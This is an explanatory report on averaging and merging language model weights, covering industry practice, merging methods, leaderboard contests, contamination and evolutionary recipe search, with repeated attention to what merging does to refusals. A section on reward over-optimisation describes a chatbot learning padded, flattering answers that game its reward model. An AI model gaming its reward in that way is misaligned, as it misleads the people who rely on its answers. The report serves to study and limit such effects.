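Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers averaging in a single sentence. At each stage of post-training, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or hyperparameters. The stages were reward modelling, which trains a network to predict which answers people prefer; supervised fine-tuning on example answers; and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The passage doesn't include the number of models in each average, how Meta chose them, or a safety score for the result.

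Later reports give more detail, and many describe averaging at an earlier stage, on the base model. Averaging at that stage poses less risk to refusals, because the base model has few of them and the main safety training comes afterwards.

The best documented examples come from Ai2, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data and methods. For the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 averaged checkpoints from three or four runs of midtraining, a late phase of pre-training on higher-quality text. In tests on six data mixtures, the average of three checkpoints, one from each run, always matched or beat the best single one.

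For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 averaged two midtraining runs of its 32-billion-parameter model that differed in their random seed. The runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, and the averaged model scored 69.7. Ai2 kept the averaged model because of gains like this one. Early trials with the 7-billion-parameter model showed no similar gain, so Ai2 used a single run for that model. Ai2 used benchmark scores to decide whether to average, but weighted the two runs equally. It also kept four benchmarks out of development to guard against overfitting.

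Two runs is far fewer than the 72 in the CLIP experiment. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) notes that soups help most when they combine many diverse checkpoints, which is impractical for large models. Averaging checkpoints from a single run requires no additional runs. Ai2 also did this, merging the last three checkpoints of the phase that taught the 32-billion-parameter model to handle long texts.

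*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also describe averaging checkpoints from a single run, while *Limite 1B* (2026) describes averaging across runs.

| Base model | What the developers averaged | What benchmarks decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Recent checkpoints of one run | Compared merged and unmerged checkpoints; the base model chosen for alignment was a merge |
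| German–English model | Late checkpoints of one run, in 22 different merges | Ranked the merges, but the developers kept an unmerged checkpoint |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | The last six checkpoints of one run, with more weight on recent ones | The merging section gives a fixed rule and no scores |
| *Limite 1B* | Three runs with different seeds and learning rates, in equal parts | Compared the soup with its ingredients on a mathematics test, MATH-500 |

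Averaging after safety training has begun is riskier. Ai2 did this with Olmo 3 Think, a version that reasons at length before answering. It ended the supervised fine-tuning stage with a weighted merge of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates, having chosen candidates with its evaluation suite and some informal questions. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 on safety after this stage, but the results don't include scores for the two original checkpoints, so we can't tell whether the merge raised or lowered safety. Later training raised the score to 68.8 in the first release and 83.6 in Olmo 3.1.

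*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes an equal-weight average of two expert models, Marathon and Sprint. The average beat both models on two benchmarks for AI agents, fell between them on a third and scored slightly below the better one on a fourth. The developers also tried SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. They preferred the plain average because it scored higher on a test of tool use. The section on merging includes no safety score.

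Cohere went further than most by including a model trained for safety in the merge for Command A. Separate teams trained expert models in areas such as code, reasoning and safety, all starting from one instruction-following model. Cohere averaged the experts after supervised fine-tuning, trained a new set from the result using preference data, and averaged those too. Staff adjusted the weights by hand, increasing an expert's weight whenever the merged model was weak in that expert's area. A total of 500 metrics informed the final model.

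The proportions must add up to 1, so giving the code expert more weight leaves less for some other expert, possibly the safety one. Cohere found that extra weight usually improved an expert's own area, but the damage to other areas was much harder to predict. To find experts that harmed the others, the teams made merges that left out one expert. They also added a little data from other areas to each expert's training, and concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than how good each one was.

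After merging, Cohere "polished" the model with more supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, rather than relying on the merge to make it safe. Cohere says this polishing contributed more than anything else to safe and helpful answers. Its tests include XSTest and internal safety datasets, but the finished model's scores reflect both the polishing and the merge.

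Researchers at Meta have since used benchmark scores to choose both which models to average and how much weight to give each. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools. They identified categories of the benchmark in which different models do well, picked the best model for each, and tried mixtures in steps of 10%. With 70-billion-parameter models, the best mixture was 50% xLAM-2, 30% watt-tool and 20% CoALM. It scored 80.68%, about two points more than xLAM-2 alone, even though CoALM's own overall score was only 54.49%.

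With steps of this size, there are 36 ways to divide the weight among three models. Maiti and colleagues chose the best mixture using the same leaderboard scores they reported, because the benchmark has no separate validation set. Some of the two-point gain may therefore be luck. Averaging seems to help even without such a search, since about 100 randomly mixed soups had a mean score of 52.75% on this benchmark, compared with 49.85% for about 500 unmixed checkpoints.

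To check for overfitting, the team tested the 8-billion-parameter soup on other skills. It beat all three ingredients on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but scored lower than the best of them on following instructions (64.0% against 67.8%) and on long documents. None of the benchmarks in the main text measures refusals, but Maiti and colleagues recommend testing soups for safety and bias, and advise against mixing aligned models with unaligned or "uncensored" ones.

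### Protection against over-optimising a reward

But there is also an argument that averaging makes models safer. It concerns reward models, the networks that predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot trains to earn high scores from a reward model. If training goes on long enough, the chatbot finds answers that score well but that people don't like. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

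Alexandre Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in *WARM* (2024), short for weight averaged reward models. They fine-tuned several reward models from a shared starting point, averaged their weights, and used the averaged model to train the chatbot.

Suppose three reward models each give an honest summary 7 out of 10. A padded, flattering summary gets 10 from the first model, which overrates flattery, and 5 and 4 from the others. A chatbot trained against the first model alone learns to flatter. The flattering summary averages only 6.3 across all three, so training against the average score favors the honest one. WARM averages the models' weights instead of their scores, which takes much less compute. This works only if the averaged network behaves roughly like an ensemble, and Wortsman and colleagues had found that soups and ensembles perform similarly unless the learning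 rate is high.

Averaging had helped image classifiers handle images unlike their training data, which also supports using it for reward models. As a chatbot trains, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to score unfamiliar material. In DeepMind's experiments on summarisation, a model trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. Averaging also made the reward models less likely to memorise wrong labels in their training data.

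A second DeepMind paper, *WARP* (2024), averaged the chatbots. It trained several to increase a reward, merged them with SLERP, and then moved the result partway back towards the model they started from. Each chatbot drifts in its own direction during this training, so merging should keep the improvements they share and weaken the individual drift.

Developers have since adopted parts of both ideas. Meta averaged reward models for Llama 3. Cohere blended experts with their original model to recover skills lost in training, and noted the similarity to WARP. It also tried SLERP and found no significant improvement over plain averaging. The developers of Occamy-1.0 had a similar result. Those comparisons measured skills, not whether averaging prevents reward hacking.

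The protection doesn't carry over automatically to soups whose ingredients a benchmark has picked. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between models. Suppose model i has the error s + eᵢ, where s is common to all the models and eᵢ is its own. If the average of k models behaves like an ensemble, its error is

s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)/k

When the individual errors are independent, averaging k models divides their typical size by the square root of k, so nine models cut it to a third. The shared error s doesn't shrink. If training on the same mathematics problems made every checkpoint lose some of its refusals, the average will have lost them too. Averaging reward models has the same limit. If the raters all preferred long answers, every reward model trained on their ratings will score long answers higher, and so will the average.

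Choosing checkpoints by score also makes their errors less independent. A greedy soup keeps the checkpoints whose average happens to do well on one set of validation questions, so it is more likely to include errors that help on those questions, and these are less likely to cancel out.

WARM also differs from a soup picked by benchmark score because it averages reward models, which do the scoring, and this makes the scoring harder to exploit. In the soup, the averaged model is the one being scored, on a fixed list of questions, and adding more checkpoints doesn't make that list any harder to exploit.

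## Merging fine-tuned models by hand for public leaderboards, 2022 to 2024

Meta, Cohere and Ai2 mostly averaged models that they had trained themselves, while hobbyists merged models that strangers had trained for different jobs and put online. The hobbyists started with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which came out in 2022. People fine-tuned it for anime, photorealism and many other styles, and then mixed the results. Akiba and colleagues write that for some time these merges were the most popular versions, ahead of both the original model and the individual fine-tunes. Plain averaging was less reliable for language models, so researchers developed methods that treat each model as a set of changes to a shared base.

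### Task vectors

A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of its base model, so it records what fine-tuning changed. In task arithmetic, which dates from 2022, the merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Here τ₁ is the first model's task vector and λ₁ is its merge coefficient. If the coefficients add up to 1, the base cancels out and the result is a weighted average of the models, so a uniform soup of five models is task arithmetic with every coefficient at 0.2. The coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so someone can add the changes from two models at full strength, whereas an average would halve both.

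Task vectors interfere with each other when one model's fine-tuning raised a weight and another's lowered it, because the two changes partly cancel. Small, unimportant changes also add noise. TIES deals with both problems in three steps:

1. *Trim.* Keep only the largest changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. *Elect signs.* For each weight, add up the changes that are left. If the total is positive, the elected sign is plus, and otherwise it is minus.
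3. *Merge.* For each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign, and ignore the others.

The result is a single task vector, which is multiplied by a coefficient and added to the base.

DARE sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p, the drop rate, and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). At a drop rate of 0.9, about a tenth of the changes remain, each ten times as large, so the expected change to every weight stays the same. Dropping changes also reduces overlap between task vectors. If two vectors each keep a random tenth of their changes, both will change a given weight only about 1% of the time. People then combine the resulting vectors by task arithmetic or TIES.

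The arc that SLERP follows between two sets of weights has this formula:

SLERP(θ₁, θ₂, t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) × θ₁ + sin(tΩ) × θ₂] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t runs from 0 to 1. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5) on a straight line, which is shorter than either parent, and about (0.71, 0.71) on the arc, which has the same length as both. But the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base point in almost the same direction, so the line and the arc nearly coincide. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, merged a medical model with Meta's Llama 2 chat model both ways, and the results were within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks. Meta had given the chat model extensive safety training, but the benchmarks tested only medical and general knowledge, not safety.

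A language model is a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Layer stacking, which hobbyists call "frankenmerging", copies whole layers from several models into a longer series without changing their weights. Goliath-120b, a popular large model of the time, was made this way. Akiba and colleagues note that almost everyone used much the same stacking recipe, with very little trial and error to improve it.

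### A worked example

Suppose one model has been fine-tuned for mathematics and another for safety, and each task vector has only four numbers. The trimming step keeps the three largest changes in each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics task vector | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Safety task vector | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Task arithmetic, both coefficients 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
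| Mathematics, trimmed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Safety, trimmed | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | − |
| TIES, coefficient 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Whose change survives TIES | Both | Mathematics | Safety | Mathematics |

Task arithmetic blends the models' changes on every weight, whereas TIES keeps only one model's change on three of the four. On weight 2, where the models disagree, TIES discards the safety model's change because the mathematics model's change was larger. On weight 3, it keeps the safety model's full change of 0.4 because trimming removed the small opposing change from the mathematics model. TIES can therefore preserve a specialist's changes where no other model made a large change, which may be why Kozodoi and colleagues' TIES merge kept more of its refusals than their plain average did.

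Doubling the safety task vector's coefficient before the election reverses which parent the merged model follows on weight 2. The safety change becomes −0.6, which outweighs the mathematics change of 0.5, so the elected sign flips to minus and the mathematics change is dropped.

### Settings that somebody has to choose

These formulas don't give the right coefficients, drop rate or amount of trimming. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used a coefficient of 1.0 for task arithmetic but 0.1 for TIES, and kept only the largest 10% of changes. For two models that the DARE researchers merged, *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) gives a drop rate of 0.3 and, for one of them, a coefficient of 0.8. People usually found these values by trial and error, as Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) complain in *MERGE³*. Akiba and colleagues report that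 many considered merging "a form of black art or alchemy".

A bad choice of merge settings can destroy one skill while scores for other skills still look good. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, merged three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, one of them a mathematics specialist. With one set of TIES settings, the merge scored only 8.79% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. With DARE added to the same settings, it scored 65.73%. Yet the merge without DARE had the best score in the comparison on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would have kept it.

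The order of merging also affects the score. SLERP combines only two models at a time, so Hu and colleagues merged two of the three and then merged in the third. The final model's average over three benchmarks was 58.84, 61.35 or 68.11, depending on the order.

The number of possible recipes grows very quickly with the number of settings. Three parents, each with a coefficient and a drop rate, give six settings, and trying ten values for each makes a million recipes, even before choosing which parents to use. At an hour per test, one machine would take more than a century to try them all. Merging is therefore a search problem that requires a score to compare recipes.

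### A contest with free scoring

Mergekit, free software described by Goddard and colleagues, helped make merging models for leaderboards popular. Users write a merge recipe as a short text file, which others can copy and alter without writing any code. The software loads only the weights it needs at each step, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. By 2024 people had used it to make thousands of models.

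The score came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models, ran from 2023. Its staff had found it nearly impossible to reproduce other developers' published results, so they set out to test every model with the same questions in the same way. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face tested it on spare capacity in its computing cluster. The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, and four tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning called ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and Winogrande. The page had more than two million visitors in ten months, according to *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024).

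Together these gave the community all the parts of an evolutionary search. Merging produced new candidates, the leaderboard measured their fitness, and people selected high-ranked models as parents for their next merge. Akiba and colleagues observed that by March 2024 merges dominated the top of the leaderboard. Fully trained models soon slipped below merges that included them, which annoyed the people who had paid for the training. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, one user complained of rivals who released versions days apart to gain a fraction of a point.

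Such gains were often too small to distinguish from noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which alone adds about 0.2 points of noise to the six-benchmark average. The leaderboard also had no separate validation and test sets. Contestants chose parent models using the same public questions used for the final ranking, and they could run those questions themselves as often as they liked.

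The usual estimate, from a footnote by Mencattini and colleagues, is that merges made up around 30% of the whole leaderboard in early 2025. The figure is rough because it depends on labels that were often wrong. In August 2024, a user in *Incorrect hide filters on some models* found models that the database listed as merges in one column and as "not merged" in another. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, another user reported merges that competed as trained models. The true share could be higher.

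### Merges of merges

A merged model has the same shape as its parents, so it can be merged again. Fourrier and colleagues write that some of the top models came from more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning and merging, and that their makers could easily lose track of what had gone into them. When the user gate369 complained about the treatment of merges in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, Hugging Face's staff replied that they now had "merges of merges of merges of deleted models".

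This made it hard to trace contamination, which is when a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers instead of working them out, and a merged model can inherit the memorized answers through its parent's weights. The merged model then scores well, which makes it more attractive as a parent for further merges. In terms of the Price equation, contamination covaries positively with the number of offspring, so it spreads even if nobody intends to cheat.

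Forum users believed they had found a case. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a user called rishiraj described a model named Marcoroni-7B-v3, which was suspected of containing GSM8K questions and had become a popular parent before its owners deleted it. Another user traced a line of descent:

Marcoroni-7B-v3 → Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 → Marcoro14-7B-slerp → distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp → Beagle14-7B → NeuralBeagle14-7B

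The last two were by Maxime Labonne, who had made many leading merges and written popular guides to the method. Labonne replied, "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models", asked Hugging Face to flag them, and started again from cleaner parent models. One of the two merges in *Language Models are Super Mario* combined NeuralBeagle14-7B with another descendant of Beagle14-7B, so the paper's demonstration of DARE may have been contaminated by the same leaked questions.

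Nobody proved the case against Marcoroni-7B-v3, and Hugging Face had not flagged it. People also disagreed about how much of the merges' scores contamination explained. One sceptical tester in gate369's thread said that merges scoring about 76 performed no better in use than an ordinary fine-tune scoring 66.7, and worse than much larger models that ranked below them. But a model maker argued that leaked mathematics questions couldn't add two points on ARC, a science test, and Labonne thought the merges seemed better than uncontaminated models. These are all impressions from people who tried the models, some of whom had models competing on the leaderboard.

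Hugging Face's view was closer to the sceptics'. Fourrier and colleagues wrote that choosing parent models by their scores on certain benchmarks seemed to raise the merged models' scores on those benchmarks without making them better in real use, but that this needed more research. This is the organisers' clearest statement that selection had made the score a worse measure of what it was supposed to test.

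### Filters, new tests and closure

Hugging Face's staff didn't want to ban merges, because some were good. They began with a voluntary "merge" tag. Later they hid both tagged models and "moerges" by default. Moerges combine several existing models into a system that sends each piece of text to only some of them. They announced this filter in *Merge tags for MoE models* and noted that it worked only if models were tagged correctly.

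In June 2024 the leaderboard's maintainers replaced all six benchmarks. The new set included GPQA, whose science questions are kept behind an access barrier to limit leaks, and tests recent enough that few models could have trained on them. Users could now vote on which models to test first, and a "maintainer's choice" filter showed only models from a hand-picked list of trusted developers.

The staff also changed how they averaged the scores, so that random guessing scored zero on every test. They gave an example with one open-ended test and one test with two choices per question. Model A scores 0 on the open-ended test and 52 on the two-choice test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A is ahead on the old average, by 26 to 25. But 52 is barely better than the 50 expected from guessing, and on the new scale B is ahead by 5 to 2. Anyone choosing a parent from the top of the table would now choose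 B.

Changing the tests was also a check on the old scores. Hugging Face reported in its announcement, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, that some models with high GSM8K scores got almost nothing on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. These models may have memorised GSM8K answers, or the MATH problems may simply have been too hard for them. The announcement doesn't identify which of them were merges. The new top ten were all companies' models, but this isn't good evidence against merges either, because Hugging Face tested its hand-picked models first.

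Many merges returned to the leaderboard, and Hugging Face warned in the leaderboard's *FAQ* that their better test results did not always carry over to real situations. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the leaderboard took its last submissions on 13 March 2025 and that its creators said it had become obsolete. By then it had evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. When burtenshaw announced the closure on the site on 14 March, one contributor replied that model makers had lost their only way to compete with each other.

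### No control group, and no test of refusals

The contest shows that people can push merged models to the top of a public ranking very cheaply, and that suspected contamination can pass from parent models to the models merged from them. It is much harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from selection. Nobody ran a second community that chose parent models at random, so the effects of real improvement, leaked questions and luck are hard to separate.

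Hu and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of this practice, on a very small scale. They started with three models, repeatedly merged the best ones with SLERP, and returned the results to the pool. This raised the average score on three benchmarks from 66.28, for the best original model, to 68.72. Merging randomly chosen parents raised it to 68.55. Nearly all of the gain came from repeated merging, and choosing parents by score added only 0.17 points. Selection could matter more in a pool of thousands of models, which would offer far more variety.

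They also found that the selected line soon stopped improving. By the second generation, its best models were closely related, with very similar task vectors, and merging them again brought no gain. Adding a less related model raised the average to 69.06. Scores in the family tree of yamshadow experiment 28-7B, one of the leaderboard's top merges, also rose quickly and then levelled off. Hu and colleagues compare this to inbreeding, and it resembles the loss of variety in population-based training.

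Neither version of the leaderboard tested whether a model would refuse a harmful request, so merging a model with one that rarely refused could have removed most of its refusals without lowering its rank. TruthfulQA came closest to a test of alignment, and it was one of the two benchmarks that Hugging Face singled out for contamination. Some of the models used in merges probably rarely refused such requests. In the discussion about a separate leaderboard, one user recommended merging models from the Dolphin family with others because their weaknesses didn't overlap, and another suggested a Dolphin model as a starting point for anyone who wanted an "uncensored" one.

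## Evolutionary search for merging recipes, from 2024

Leaderboard contestants had mostly guessed their merge settings. In 2024 Akiba and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for them instead. They optimized for solving mathematics problems in Japanese, which the leaderboard didn't measure. At about the same time Maxime Labonne was running an experiment called Automerger, which merged two random models from the leaderboard's top 20 by one of two standard methods. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this approach would produce models overfitted to the leaderboard's benchmarks.

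### Mixing weights and choosing a path

The simpler of Sakana's two searches varies how much of each parent goes into the merge. The team combined DARE with TIES, so the search had to set a merge coefficient and a density (the share of changes that DARE keeps) for each of the three parents, or six numbers in total. It also tried separate numbers for different groups of layers but saw no real improvement, probably because about a thousand problems are too few to tune so many settings.

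The other search automates frankenmerging. It leaves every weight unchanged and looks for a path through the layers. Two models with 32 layers each provide 64 layers to choose from. If a path has 60 steps, and each step can use any layer or none, there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹⁰⁹. Early trials suggested that shuffled layers usually work badly, so the team listed all 64 layers in order three times and gave each of the 192 places an on-off switch. This cuts the number of paths to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, while keeping most of the sensible ones.

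A layer in a new position receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the search also sets a scaling factor for each jump between layers. When the team reset these factors to 1 in the finished model, its performance fell by more than 20 percent.

The team also combined the two searches by first evolving a weight merge, then using it as one of the two models in a path search. The resulting model has 10 billion parameters instead of 7 billion because the path passes through more layers than either of the two models it combines has.

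### One generation of CMA-ES

Both searches used CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It samples candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts that distribution towards the best ones. The distribution has a centre m, a step size σ, and a matrix C that describes its shape. For the weight search, Akiba and colleagues started every setting at 0.5 with a step size of 1/6, so about two thirds of the first values fell between 0.33 and 0.67. The number of candidates per generation depends on n, the number of settings:

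candidates = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋

With six settings this gives nine candidates, so a run of 1,000 candidates lasts about 111 generations. Each generation goes like this:

1. *Sample.* Draw nine recipes, each equal to m + σz, where z is a random draw from a bell curve with the shape C.
2. *Build.* Merge the three parents according to each recipe.
3. *Score.* Give all nine models the 1,069 Japanese problems and rank them by accuracy.
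4. *Move the centre.* Replace m with a weighted average of the best four recipes. In the standard version they get about 49%, 28%, 16% and 7% of the weight.
5. *Reshape.* Stretch the distribution in the directions where the good recipes lay. If they paired a high Japanese density with a low mathematics coefficient, later samples will tend to pair them too.
6. *Resize.* Increase σ if the centre has kept moving the same way over recent generations, and reduce it if the moves have cancelled out.

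If the best four recipes, in order, had Japanese coefficients of 0.70, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.40, the centre for that setting would move from 0.50 to about 0.64. Each recipe's weight depends only on its rank, so a recipe that solves just one more problem than another gets more weight.

The parent models never change during the search, unlike the workers in population-based training. Every candidate merges the same three models, and apart from DARE's random choices, six numbers determine everything about it, including any change in its refusals.

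The path search was larger, with 128 candidates in each of 100 generations. The team scored them on batches of 200 problems and held back another 200 of the 1,069 to decide which snapshot to keep. For the weight search, the team held back no problems and kept the candidate with the highest accuracy on all 1,069.

### A model that does mathematics in Japanese

The score required both correct mathematics and reasoning in Japanese, and each parent lacked one of the two. The mathematics results below are for the 250 test problems.

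| Model | Japanese mathematics test (%) | Average of nine Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma, the Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Layer stacking, standard recipe | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| TIES, standard settings | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE-TIES, standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved path | 36.4 | 53.2 |
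| Evolved weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved weights, then path | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The comparison with DARE-TIES best shows what the search added, because the parents and merging method are the same and only the six numbers differ. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 52.0%. The evolved coefficients were nearly equal and added up to almost 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes. The search also kept far more of the Japanese parent's changes than of the others'. That parent descends from a model trained on 100 billion extra tokens of Japanese, and DARE tends to do damage when it removes parts of changes that large.

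For comparison, the team fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems, with several learning rates and two training methods. The best result was 43.2%. Fine-tuning also harmed general Japanese ability more than merging did. WizardMath's average fell from 60.1 to 55.9, and Abel's fell from 56.5 to 37.5 when the team trained all its weights. Gradient descent can change billions of weights in whatever way helps with the problems, while a search over six numbers can only produce mixtures of the parents.

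The method also worked with other parent models. With a different mathematics model in place of WizardMath, evolved weights scored 52.4%. Merging two 13-billion-parameter parents that scored 13.2% and 8.0% produced a model that scored 31.2%, or 34.0% when a path search was added. A path search on those larger models also gave a clue to how path search works. It skipped layer 30 of the mathematics model, and when the team deleted that layer from the original model, without any merging, its score rose from 8% to 10%. In other cases, the mathematics model had already reasoned correctly, but in English, and the evolved path got it to answer in Japanese.

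Akiba and colleagues also tested the search with irrelevant parents, adding Mistral models specialised in biomedicine or in other languages, such as German and Arabic. They rescaled the coefficients to account for the larger number of parents. The merged model scored 50.0% with no irrelevant parents, 46.8% with one or two, 48.4% with four and 40.8% with eight, so the search coped well until the irrelevant parents greatly outnumbered the relevant ones. An irrelevant parent lowers the score, so the search favours recipes that shrink its contribution, but a parent that is good at mathematics and bad at refusing would not lower the score.

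The nine Japanese tasks are the paper's best evidence about abilities the search didn't score, because only one of them tests mathematics. Among the other eight, some scores rose a lot and some fell.

| Task | Japanese parent | Evolved weights | Evolved weights, then path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (JSQuAD) | 73.9 | 89.5 | 78.6 |
| Quiz questions (JAQKET) | 68.0 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| Rating product reviews (MARC) | 94.6 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
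| Whether one sentence follows from another (JNLI) | 72.1 | 65.7 | 50.3 |

The path search alone did much worse on product reviews, at 53.5. The combined model had the best mathematics score but was 15 points worse than the weight merge on JNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Choosing between the two by mathematics score would therefore have meant picking the one with the larger loss on JNLI. Safety training might have fared like reading comprehension or like JNLI.

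### How much of a winning score is luck?

A model that really solves half of all such problems won't solve exactly half of any particular set. The typical size of the error is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of problems. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points on 1,069 problems and 3.2 points on 250.

If 1,000 candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner would look about 3.24 × 1.53 ≈ 5 points better than it is. This is because the highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

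The real excess should be smaller, because the candidates all answer the same questions. If the set happens to contain many easy problems, every candidate's score goes up and the ranking stays the same. Selection can exploit only the luck that candidates don't share. If ρ is the correlation between two candidates' errors, the estimate becomes

excess ≈ 3.24 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible figure for merges of the same parents, the excess falls from 5 points to 2.2. Late in a CMA-ES run, the candidates are also nearly identical, so a thousand of them provide fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead reflects better performance rather than luck.

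Scoring all candidates on the same questions doesn't remove the need for a separate test set. The questions may happen to be easy or hard for every candidate, which makes all the scores too high or too low, and the winner's score also includes some luck of its own. Testing on new problems removes the selection bias but leaves ordinary noise, which is larger here because the test set is smaller. The evolved weights scored 52.0% on 250 problems, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 46% to 58%.

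That is still far above the 35.2% for unoptimised DARE-TIES. The 8.8-point lead over the best fine-tune is about twice its standard error if the two models' errors are treated as independent. The combined method's lead over the weight merge is much weaker evidence, since 55.2% and 52.0% differ by only eight problems. Akiba and colleagues also tried every pairing and order of models in the path search and reported the best. If they chose it by test score, that alone could explain a gain of this size.

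Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the numbers needed to see this effect in *EvoGM*, a later merging system. They searched for recipes on small validation sets, usually of 200 questions, and tested the winners on up to 1,000 others. They also scored the base model on both sets. The search did not select the base model, so measuring gains against it removes the effect of any difference in difficulty between the sets.

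| Benchmark | Gain over the base model on validation (points) | Gain on test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| NLGraph, problems about networks | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.0 | 1.6 |

The gain is real on the first two benchmarks, but nearly all of it disappeared on MMLU-Pro. The validation scores for MMLU-Pro are all multiples of one seventieth, so the validation set probably had only 70 questions, which would give each score a standard error of more than 5 points. With that much noise, a search can find a candidate with an impressive score even when the candidates hardly differ.

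### Fewer questions per candidate

Scoring takes up nearly all the time in these searches. Mencattini and colleagues estimated that Sakana's 1,000 candidates, each answering about 1,000 questions, would keep a single consumer graphics card busy for 62 days. Their system, MERGE³, scores each candidate on only 20 to 100 questions and estimates the rest with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different questions. It models the chance of a correct answer as

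P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·γ + β))

Here γ is a list of the model's abilities, α describes which abilities the question needs, and β is the question's difficulty. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate α and β for every question from the recorded answers of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.
2. Have each parent answer the full set once, and estimate its abilities.
3. Have each merged candidate answer the small sample. Assume that its abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, and find the weights that best fit its answers.
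4. Predict its answers to all the other questions, and combine the predictions with the real answers.

The assumption in step 3 is not always true, because merging can damage a skill that both parents have. Mencattini and colleagues defend it by saying that they only care about merges that improve performance. Their estimates were closer to the full scores than those of earlier methods.

The shortcut still reduced accuracy somewhat. On Japanese mathematics, the merges scored 34% with 20 questions, 38% with 30 or 50, and 42% with 100, against 49% for Sakana's model under the same conditions. The runs took between 10 and 21 hours. They also tried only 175 candidates, so the smaller samples may not explain the whole difference. To check that the search wasn't just fitting the prompt format, the team merged an Italian model with itself, and its score fell. A developer who scored refusals on only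 20 harmful prompts would need to be careful, since each answer would be worth five percentage points.

*Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that much of the same team built from this work. It offers 19 algorithms and accepts several scores at once, whereas Mergekit's own evolutionary mode had one algorithm, CMA-ES, and one score. Some of the 19 return a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one score without losing on another. One demonstration used a separate score on the science test ARC for each of four languages. The merged model beat all four specialists, with the largest gain in Dutch, from 50% to 69%, and the smallest in English, from 75% to 79%. Users can choose from more than 8,000 ready-made tasks or write their own scoring function, so they could add a refusal test without changing the software.

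### Evolving what gets merged

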